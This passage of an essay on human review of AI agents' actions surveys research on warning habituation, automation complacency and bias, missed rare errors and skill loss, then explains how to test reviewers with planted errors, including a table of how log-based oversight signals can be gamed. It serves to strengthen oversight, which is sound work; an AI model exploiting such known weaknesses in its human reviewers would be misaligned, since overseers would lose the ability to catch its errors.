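For the second experiment, 102 students used their own Android phones to install and rate three apps a day from an experimental app store, for 15 weekdays. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The instructions prohibited apps with any of four permissions, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to the user's credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on the four permissions, and the researchers warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed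 too many prohibited apps. The students also believed the store was unconnected to the researchers, so the danger seemed real.

At the start, students refused 87% of the prohibited apps. After three weeks they refused 64%. The researchers had randomly assigned the students to two groups. The refusal rate fell to 55% in the group that always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% in the group that saw a design that kept changing its appearance.

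Vance and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the students' decisions. For someone who always saw the same design, and setting aside the effect of breaks, it comes to this:

log odds of refusing a prohibited app = 2.08 − 0.027 × warnings seen so far

This formula gives a refusal rate of 89% for a student who has seen no warnings and 54% for one who has seen 71, the average total over the three weeks, at 4.74 a day. Each warning has a small effect, but the effects add up. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of a refusal, though the estimate is imprecise. The engineer in the control room would see more than 71 requests before lunch on her first day. Nobody has shown that her attention would follow the same curve, and it probably wouldn't, but the students' refusal rate fell with fewer than five warnings a day.

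Other things may have contributed to the decline. The students installed prohibited apps and nothing bad happened, so they may have learned that the danger was slight. They may also have grown bored with the task. Neither explains the gap of 21 percentage points between the two groups, which did the same task and differed only in whether the warning changed its look. That gap is the experiment's best evidence for habituation to the warning itself. The fall from 87% to 76% in the group whose warning changed could have any of these causes. The rarity of prohibited permissions is an unlikely cause, since 37% of the warnings listed one.

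Evidence from clinics is more mixed. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for ignored alerts. Clinicians may receive too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may respond less and less to a given alert as they keep seeing it. The researchers studied more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

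These results fit the first explanation. To test the second, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and looked for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. They found this pattern for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and thought it was probably because patients who came late in the season had already had the shot elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become habituated to reminders in general before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

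The acceptance rate is a poor proxy for the catch rate, because clinicians are often right to dismiss an alert. Clinicians overrode repeat reminders for the same patient 88% of the time when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it, which suggests that they reuse their earlier answers. But the patient's circumstances may not have changed, in which case the same answer was right.

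### Complacency about a reliable system

An engineer may notice every prompt and still not check what the agent is doing. In the classic experiment on this, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated flying task while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. They also had to catch the faults that the automation missed. For some people the automation's reliability stayed constant, and for others it alternated between higher and lower. After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures.

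When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So when people with other tasks missed failures, it was because they had moved their attention to the tasks that still needed them, and not simply because the automation had lulled them. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. An organization that calculates the reviewer's load from the number of requests alone, leaving out the engineer's phone calls and maintenance schedule, will therefore miss the cause.

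Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have objected to the term "complacency". They argue that a missed failure doesn't prove it, because even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. Researchers would have to show that she looked less often than the system's reliability warranted. This is a fair point about blame, but it matters less to the line crew. In either case, a dangerous request gets through, and the remedy is to change what competes for her attention.

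Laboratory sessions last minutes or hours. For longer periods, some of the best evidence comes from cars. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and his colleagues followed 20 volunteers who drove partially automated cars for four weeks. Ten of the cars could both keep their distance from the vehicle ahead and steer within the lane, but the driver still had to watch the road. After a month with this system, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

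The study had only ten drivers, and the researchers recorded what drivers did with their hands and eyes, not whether they missed hazards. Some of the change may have been sensible, if drivers had learned which roads the system handled well. But the study followed the same people from their first days with a system into ordinary use, so differences between careful and careless people can't explain the change, as they could in Anthropic's experiment.

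### Physicians whose AI got worse

Complacency means looking less, but people may also look, form a correct opinion and then give it up because the machine disagrees. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In a randomized trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told the physicians that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten.

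The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block, every AI recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a physician could be right only by rejecting the AI's advice. The physicians therefore caught 58% of the AI's errors, not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. In the first block, their 81% was below the 90% they would have scored by always agreeing with the AI.

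Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This step didn't help, though designers often propose it on the theory that people will defend an opinion they have committed to. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation at the outset. The first answers of those who judged first stayed about equally accurate throughout the session, so they had the knowledge they needed and some of them abandoned correct answers.

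Judging first failed to protect these physicians, but whether it made them perform worse is less certain. The difference between the groups' patterns over the four blocks was statistically significant. But each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, and chance could produce a gap of that size.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. The physicians who judged first also grew less confident in their initial answers during the session, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

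The trial has several limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students. Everyone completed the four blocks in the same order in a single session, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the failing advice was not the only change. Ten cases with a reliable system are also hardly enough for complacency to develop through experience. The physicians mostly deferred to the reputation they had been told about. Organizations give reviewers a similar description when they introduce a tool by quoting its accuracy.

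### Dangers that almost never appear

Even a fully attentive reviewer who distrusts the AI can miss problems because they are so rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered images of overlapping photographs, a task similar to searching X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem.

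One explanation uses signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. Suppose each request gives the engineer an impression of danger, which she could express as a number. Harmless requests average 0 and dangerous ones average 3, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. She refuses whenever the number exceeds some threshold. The threshold that produces the fewest errors in total is:

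threshold = 1.5 + ln(harmless requests per dangerous one) ÷ 3

The rarer the danger, the stronger the impression she should demand before refusing, if all errors count equally.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Threshold | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 21% | 0.007% |

The engineer is equally good at spotting dangerous requests in all three rows, and only her willingness to refuse changes. By this calculation, someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible would catch only a fifth of the dangerous requests in the invented network.

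But if one missed danger is as bad as 1,000 needless refusals, the best threshold goes back to about 1.5, and the engineer catches 93% of the dangerous requests. She also refuses 6.7% of the harmless ones, about 13 a day. An organization that wants a high catch rate for rare dangers has to accept such refusals. If it makes her write a report for each refusal, it pushes her toward the bottom row of the table. The averages of 0 and 3 are assumptions, and a clearer display of the crew list would move them further apart, so she could catch more dangerous requests while refusing fewer harmless ones.

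Another explanation is haste. People who have answered "nothing there" a hundred times in a row may give that answer before they have finished looking. In some experiments with simple images, people caught many of their own misses when they could correct their last response. With harder images, however, people still miss many rare targets even when they can correct their answers, so haste can't be the only cause.

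Data from a mobile game about screening baggage suggest that people are more likely to miss a kind of target when that particular kind is rare. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the invented network, dangerous requests of all kinds make up 0.1% of requests, so any particular kind is rarer still. An engineer may quickly spot the familiar mistake with a crew on the line but miss a kind of fault she has never seen. The 27% figure doesn't predict how professionals would perform, because the players were playing for fun and some items may have been harder to see.

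*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when these became rare. Researchers have mostly found the effect hard to reduce. One approach is to plant errors so that targets are less rare.

### Losing the skill to judge

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant erodes the skills its operators need when the automation fails. Operators keep their skills by using them, but in an automated plant they seldom step in, and mostly do so in unusual situations that require more skill than before. Bainbridge expected the first generation of supervisors to do reasonably well because they had once run the plant by hand, but their successors would never have had that practice.

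Her argument fits the engineer in the control room closely. At first the engineer has planned thousands of switching operations herself, so she recognizes a strange step in the agent's plan. Ten years later, her replacement may have planned none outside a training course. Mitchell and colleagues believe the same thing is beginning to happen with AI agents, though they call the evidence "emerging". They cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These habits save effort, but they may not be signs of lost skill, because a developer who could find a fault might still choose not to look.

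The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the screen. Physicians then used the system for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

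In this experiment, unlike the others, the AI was switched off when the researchers took their measurement, so the physicians could not defer to it or rely on it to look for them. They were also experienced, so the result can't come from beginners who had never learned the job.

But the study was observational. It compared different patients in the two periods, and other conditions at the centers may have changed along with the equipment. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The physicians may have kept the skill but dropped a habit, such as scanning the edges of the image without a marker to guide them. A habit might return within days of a reminder, while a lost skill needs practice. The study doesn't show which happened, and finding out would take a follow-up after retraining.

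Schlicker and colleagues note that judging a case before seeing the AI's output may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case. Their trial lasted one session, so it couldn't test this. Even if this step doesn't improve the catch rate now, it might be worth keeping if it prevents a loss of skill that would lower the rate in five years.

### Minutes, weeks and years

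The four mechanisms work at different speeds, and they leave different traces that an assessor can look for.

| Mechanism | Time scale | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Begins at the second exposure; large effects on behavior within three weeks | The catch rate recovers after days off, or when the prompt changes its appearance |
| Automation complacency | About 20 minutes in the laboratory; still growing over a month in cars | The catch rate rises when the reviewer has no other task |
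| Missing rare targets | Within a session, and for as long as the danger stays rare | She catches common kinds of error but misses rare ones, even when she looks at every item |
| Loss of skill | Possibly three months in colonoscopy; years in Bainbridge's argument | She can't find the error even with plenty of time and a warning that there is one |

The last column follows from how each mechanism works, but nobody has validated it as a diagnostic test. Several mechanisms may also be present at once. In her second year, for example, the engineer has seen more than 70,000 prompts but few dangerous requests, trusts the agent, and no longer plans much switching herself. The experiments above mostly test these conditions one at a time, so they give no basis for adding up the effects.

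Reviewers' performance can decline over different time scales, which affect how soon a measurement can go out of date. An engineer's catch rate on her first morning is a poor guide to her catch rate over the first month, because habituation and complacency have not had time to build up. A good result after a month does not show that her skills will last, since they may take years to fade. The organization will need those skills most when the agent is out of service.

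None of these experiments followed the same people for months while they reviewed an AI agent's actions. Anthropic's testers and the physicians each took part in a single session. The drivers were studied for a month, but steering a car gives constant feedback that an approval queue doesn't. The colonoscopy study covered six months, but it measured what physicians did without the AI, not how well they checked it. To find out how a reviewer's catch rate changes over a year, researchers would have to give the same reviewers dangerous items at random times throughout the year and record what else they were doing when each one arrived.

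## Testing whether reviewers still catch errors

Auditors can't detect drift from the approval rate, though it is the easiest figure to take from a log. In the invented network, an engineer who reviews every request perfectly approves 99.9% of them, and one who never looks at the requests approves 100%, a difference of one refusal every five days.

Counting an engineer's refusals over a month would not show whether she still catches dangerous requests, because she also refuses harmless ones. An engineer who made no mistakes would refuse about six requests in 30 days. One who catches 90% of the dangerous requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones would refuse about 65, and only about one in 12 of those refusals would stop anything dangerous. If her catch rate then fell to 50%, she would still refuse about 63 a month, and nobody would notice the difference.

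The approval rate also depends on the agent. Suppose the agent improves and makes one dangerous request in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000. An engineer who catches every dangerous request after the improvement refuses as often as one who caught half of them before it. A rise in approvals may therefore mean that the agent got better or that the engineer stopped reading.

### Signals in the logs

Other entries in the log are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long reviews take, how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent, and whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise. An organization with several reviewers can also compare them with each other. But each of these signals can have an innocent explanation, and each is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people have a reason to aim for it.

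| Signal | What would suggest drift | What else could explain it | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while approvals stay constant, or is the same for simple and complex requests | The engineer knows the network better; the screen loads faster | Leave the request open for a minute, then approve it |
| Requests for more information | They become rare, even for high-voltage lines | The screen now shows what she used to look up | Open the crew list every time without reading it |
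| Disagreement with the agent | It declines over months | The agent has improved, or its work has become more routine | Refuse a few harmless requests at random |
| Differences between reviewers | One engineer refuses far less often than her colleagues | She works nights, when the agent proposes other actions; her colleagues may be too cautious | Agree among themselves on a normal number of refusals |

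An investigator can rule out some of these explanations. If the software assigns requests to engineers at random for a month, differences between the engineers can't come from the work they received. A second engineer can judge a sample of old requests without seeing the first engineer's answers. Managers may also have caused the change by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance, which Gaube and colleagues list among the things that undermine oversight.

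Auditors can infer more from a short review time than from a long one. An engineer who approves a forty-line request after two seconds hasn't read it, but a two-minute review shows only that the window was open. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a reviewer who stops asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. That seems too strong, because reviewers would also stop asking questions if a better review screen answered them.

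None of these signals measures how many errors a reviewer catches. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing oversight under the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist, which an auditor might use to confirm that someone has warned the overseer about trusting AI too much and that a stop button exists. The other is to have overseers monitor the system for a set period and see whether they notice its errors and step in. Checklists are cheap, but an organization can complete one without having effective oversight. Performance tests cost more and require people who know how to run them. Planting errors in the ordinary queue reduces the cost because the reviewers are already at work.

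### How to plant an error

The established example is *threat image projection*, which many airports use to test the screeners who check X-ray images of baggage for weapons. The system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. An organization that wants to test the people who review an AI agent's requests in a similar way has to solve several practical problems.

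It should start from mistakes the agent has made in testing or in near misses, and change the details. Two experienced engineers should then examine each candidate without a time limit, and keep only those both consider dangerous. Langer and colleagues point out that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed correct answer to test against. Planted errors should therefore be clearly wrong, like putting voltage on a line with a crew on it, rather than debatable, like a questionable maintenance schedule. The mix of easy and hard errors should stay the same from one test to the next, or a change in the mix will look like a change in how well the engineer catches errors.

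An approved planted request must not be able to operate the breaker. It is safest to put the request only on the approval screen, so that the control system never receives the answer, and to add a software block as a second protection. Staff should test this setup on a simulator first. They should never add an invented crew to the real crew list, because other people rely on that list. Engineers have to treat every request as real, since someone who assumes an alarming request is a test might approve it and expect the software to stop it.

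The software should give planted requests the same format as real ones and send them at random times, including nights and busy hours, so that reviewers can't tell them apart. Engineers should know that the organization plants errors, but not when. They will find out eventually, and it is better if they hear it from the people running the test.

The engineer learns the result as soon as she answers. If she refused a planted request, this also keeps her from calling a crew off a line for no reason. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes an airport system in which screeners see a message when they catch or miss a projected image. They also see one when they raise an alarm and no image was projected, which means the suspicious object is really in the bag. If an image was projected, the screener has to examine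 the bag again without it. Similarly, if the control room software plants an error by altering a real request, the original has to come back to the engineer because it still needs a decision.

The record of each planted error should include the kind of error, the time of day, the queue length, and whether the engineer opened the crew list. If she opened the list and still approved, she may have misunderstood it, in which case telling her to be more careful won't help. The organization also has to count refusals of harmless requests, because an engineer who refuses everything will catch every planted error. For this reason, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes, depending on whether a threat was present and whether the screener reported one.

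### Do planted threats measure real detection?

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners had seen about 1.2 million projected images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The study compared screeners' results in nearly 1,200 of these tests with their scores on projected images from the half-year before and after.

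Screeners who caught more projected images also caught more of the real items in covert tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, after adjusting for item type, test difficulty and checkpoint. This is good evidence that the scores reflect the ability to detect real items. An earlier study by Stephen Mitroff and colleagues had less clear results, with a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

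However, the scores overstated how well screeners caught real threats. Screeners found 79% of the real items in the covert tests and a higher share of the projected ones. A screener who catches 90% of projected images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats. An organization can therefore use planted errors to track changes over time and compare reviewers, but it shouldn't put the result directly into the formula for dangerous actions that take effect.

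Whether projecting threats improves detection is much less certain. It could help because screeners get regular feedback, which they otherwise rarely would, and because threats become less rare. The share of projected images that screeners caught rose over the four years. But the airport had no comparison group without projection, and the rise could have come from experience, training, better hiring, or familiarity with images that stayed in use for years. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate these causes. They also lacked usable data on false alarms, so some screeners may have caught more threats by flagging more bags.

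A baggage screener looks for a shape, while an engineer reviewing an approval queue has to work out what a switching action would do. This difference could affect how well findings from baggage screening apply to AI oversight. The evidence on AI oversight itself is thin. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) observe in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most work on it is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors in an agent's output to test its overseer, but the detection studies they cite come from baggage screening.

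### How many planted errors are enough

If an engineer catches a share *c* of planted errors, and each one is an independent trial, then:

chance of catching all *n* = *c* to the power of *n*

An engineer who catches 90% of errors has a 4.7% chance (0.9 to the power of 29) of catching all 29 planted errors, and an engineer with a lower catch rate has a smaller chance. So if an engineer catches all 29, the result supports a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Supporting a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 planted errors without a miss, and supporting 99% takes 299.

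This test is hard to pass. An engineer with a 90% catch rate will fail it 95% of the time, and one who catches 98% will still miss at least one of the 29 planted errors in 44% of tests. A single miss therefore isn't evidence that the check has failed, although a perfect score is good evidence that it works. If the test allows one miss, it needs 46 planted errors instead of 29 to support a 90% catch rate.

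To detect decline, it makes more sense to set a number of misses that triggers an investigation. For example, the organization could plant 30 errors and investigate if the engineer misses seven or more.

| True catch rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 50% | More than 99% |

The alarm rarely goes off for an engineer who performs as the designers assumed and usually goes off for one whose catch rate has fallen to 70%, but it is unreliable in between. An engineer who catches 24 of 30 errors has a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 92%.

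The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of tests. If four engineers with a 90% catch rate each take this test four times a year, there is about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm that year. An alarm should therefore lead to more planted errors and a conversation before anyone concludes that the engineer has stopped reading. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. An engineer who is usually careful may miss many of the 30 errors if they all arrive during one exhausting week, so it is better to spread them out.

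Planting errors is much faster than waiting for real ones. In the invented network, 30 dangerous requests take about 150 days to arrive, and nobody may learn about the ones the engineer approved. Airports add planted threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. If the control room used the 1% rate, it would get two planted errors a day and reach 30 in 15 days. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take the engineer one minute a day.

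Comparing people with each other takes more data, because competent reviewers may differ only slightly. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners instead of chance. They estimated it by splitting each screener's results into two halves and calculating how closely the halves agreed. Reliability grows with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula, in which *r* is the current reliability and *k* is how many times as many images the longer test has:

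new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. The formula predicts that 159 images, 1.71 times as many, would give 0.8. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person.

By the last half-year, the test needed 324 images to reach a reliability of 0.8, twice as many as at the start, because most screeners now caught nearly everything and their scores differed little. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. For an AI agent's requests, this means retiring planted errors that everyone catches, while keeping a fixed set of the others so that scores stay comparable.

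### How an average can hide a reviewer who no longer looks

Suppose ten engineers share the network's requests equally. Nine catch every dangerous request, and the tenth approves everything without reading. Their average catch rate is 90%, as the designers assumed. If each engineer gets three planted errors, the group misses three out of 30, too few to trigger an alarm set at seven misses. But the tenth engineer still approves about seven dangerous requests a year.

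A few planted errors are enough to identify an engineer who has stopped looking entirely, provided someone examines each person's results separately. That engineer would miss three out of three, while one who catches 90% of errors would miss all three only once in 1,000 times.

Finding one engineer whose score has fallen to 70% takes far longer. Each of the ten engineers handles 20 requests a day, so at a planting rate of 1% she gets one planted error every five days and needs 150 days to reach 30. At 4%, she needs about 38 days. An average can also hide a weakness that all ten share. If 27 of the 30 planted errors involve a crew on the line and three involve an overloaded transformer, the group could miss every transformer fault and still score 90%.

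### When reviewers learn to spot the planted errors

If planted errors look artificial, reviewers may learn to look for signs of a test instead of the danger. Airport screeners have reported recognizing some projected threat images this way. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport's system. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. Others showed a threat where no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

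These flaws had little effect on the overall catch rate. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger showed the same 600 images, with and without the threat, to 83 other screeners. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but they were so uncommon that they raised the overall catch rate by only about one percentage point. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find once the researchers accounted for other features of the image.

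The choice of bag had a much larger effect. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the catch rate fell by about ten points. The estimate for odd angles comes from a statistical model of existing images, so it depends on the model's assumptions. Still, the results suggest that an organization should worry more about planting errors that are too easy to catch than about small signs that the errors were planted.

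In an approval queue, engineers might recognize a planted request because its ticket number is out of sequence or because it doesn't fit the agent's earlier plan. The organization can check for such signs by giving engineers a pile of old requests, half of them planted, and asking them to pick out the planted ones. The planted requests in the pile should be harmless versions, so that engineers can't identify them by their danger. If engineers do better than chance, the planted requests need to be better disguised. An approval queue has an advantage over most checkpoints because an engineer normally sees only what is on her screen, so staff can prepare and check the whole request. Airports can do the same where screeners can't see the real bag, by showing them a complete stored image that someone has checked in advance.

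Covert tests remain useful even when the projected threats are well disguised. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected threats may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the system reports that it projected nothing. Covert tests make screeners expect real threats, and also test the rest of the checkpoint, such as hand searches of bags. The equivalent in a control room would be an exercise in which the engineer has to refuse a request, stop the agent and warn the crew.

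### Planted errors are less rare than real ones

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so planting errors to test reviewers also changes the catch rate being measured. If 0.1% of requests already look dangerous, planting errors in another 1% means an engineer sees dangerous-looking requests about eleven times as often. She will probably catch a larger share of them than she would without the planted errors.

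This is a serious problem if the organization plants errors only during an audit, because the reviewer's score that week would overstate her catch rate for the rest of the year. If planting continues all year and she can't tell planted errors from real ones, the higher frequency should help her catch both, and her score reflects how well she does on her normal queue. To find out how much her catch rate depends on the frequency, the organization could plant errors in 1% of requests for some months and 0.25% for others, and compare the results.

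Continuously planting errors won't help engineers catch kinds that nobody thought to plant. They may even pay less attention to those kinds, because they have learned which ones usually appear. New kinds should therefore be added to the collection regularly, including some that the agent has never produced.

### Who sees the results

Planted errors and detailed logs produce a record of how well each person works. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that organizations may reuse the data to evaluate performance. Airports already use such data to evaluate screeners. EU rules require screeners who score below a threshold to take further training, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their scores.

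Hiding individual results from everyone would protect all reviewers, including any who approve everything. A reasonable compromise is to show each reviewer's results to her and to one person outside her line of management, who can take her off the review queue until she has trained and passed another test. Her manager would see only the team's results and whether someone has followed up each alarm. The organization should state these limits before it starts testing, and delete individual records after a fixed period.

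The small sample is another reason for restraint in judging individual engineers. Thirty planted errors are enough to justify a closer look, but an engineer who catches 24 may be as good at reviewing as a colleague who catches 27. If her pay depends on the difference, she also has a strong reason to ask her colleagues what the planted requests look like.

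## When a whole organization accepts the shortcut

Planted errors can reveal that one engineer has stopped reading requests. They help less when her colleagues, her manager and the people who wrote the procedure all think reading every request is unnecessary, because then nobody treats a low score as a problem. Accident researchers have four main accounts of how an organization comes to accept such a shortcut.

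### Vaughan, Snook, Rasmussen and Dekker

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design allowed no damage to the rings, but damage appeared anyway:

1. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas ate about 0.05 inches into one ring. Engineers looked for a local cause and flights continued.
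2. In 1984 the damage returned. Tests indicated that a ring would still seal with almost twice as much material missing as on the second flight, so NASA classed the damage as an acceptable risk.
3. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past a ring. They suspected the cold, but again judged the risk acceptable.
4. In April 1985 a ring failed to seal and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA imposed a formal bar on launches until someone solved the problem, and a manager then waived the bar for each flight that followed.
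5. On January 27, 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers challenged them, and the company's own managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard.

By then the rings had suffered damage on 14 of 24 flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an introduction to this research. Vaughan found a repeated cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, engineers acknowledged and studied it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe return then became evidence for the next review. Managers had mostly followed the rules, including those for granting waivers, though Vaughan had expected to find them breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule. She also described *structural secrecy*, in which the way an organization divides its work keeps a warning from the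 people who need it, even if nobody hides anything.

Scott Snook, a former military officer, studied a case in which no group formally accepted a shortcut. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes what Snook called *practical drift*, the "slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Orders required fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopters routinely went in first, and they used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Each unit's habits suited its own work and did no harm while the units rarely depended on each other. On the day of the shootdown they did, and the fighter pilots assumed everyone else was following the written plan.

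The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was more interested in what pushes practice away from the plan. In a 1997 paper he described work as moving within a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organization goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes impossible, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push work away from the first boundary and workers push it away from the second, so it tends to move toward the third, which is hard to see until someone crosses it. In the invented electricity network, suppose the agent's requests grow by 10% a year while the engineer still has 100 minutes a day to read them. After seven years she has about 390 requests a day instead of 200, and her time for each has fallen from 30 seconds to about 15 without anyone deciding to cut it.

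Sidney Dekker, in *Drift into Failure* (2011), added that the bodies meant to protect safety can take part in the drift. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after a poorly greased screw in the tail wore out. The interval between greasings had grown from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550 in several steps, each a modest increase over the one before. The regulator accepted these changes, but nobody seems to have decided that greasing the screw one-eighth as often was safe.

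The accounts overlap, but they lead an investigator to different evidence. An investigator following Vaughan would read the documents in which people explained why a departure was acceptable. One following Snook would ask each team what it assumes the other teams do. One following Rasmussen would examine budgets and workloads, and one following Dekker would examine the total change since the beginning, including change in the regulators. The main weakness of the evidence is that all four worked largely backwards from accidents.

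### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The human check was an operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes in unusual detail how Uber supervised that check.

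The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward it. On an earlier pass through the stretch of road where the crash happened, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. On the final pass, she looked down for about five seconds and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react in time. It called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

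Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, explaining that a new tablet had made the notes easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard, since the second person could also spot hazards and remind the first of her duties. If two people each looked away a third of the time, independently, both would be looking away only a ninth of the time. That probably overstates the benefit, because the second operator also had a laptop to look at, but having a colleague in the next seat would also deter most people from streaming a television show.

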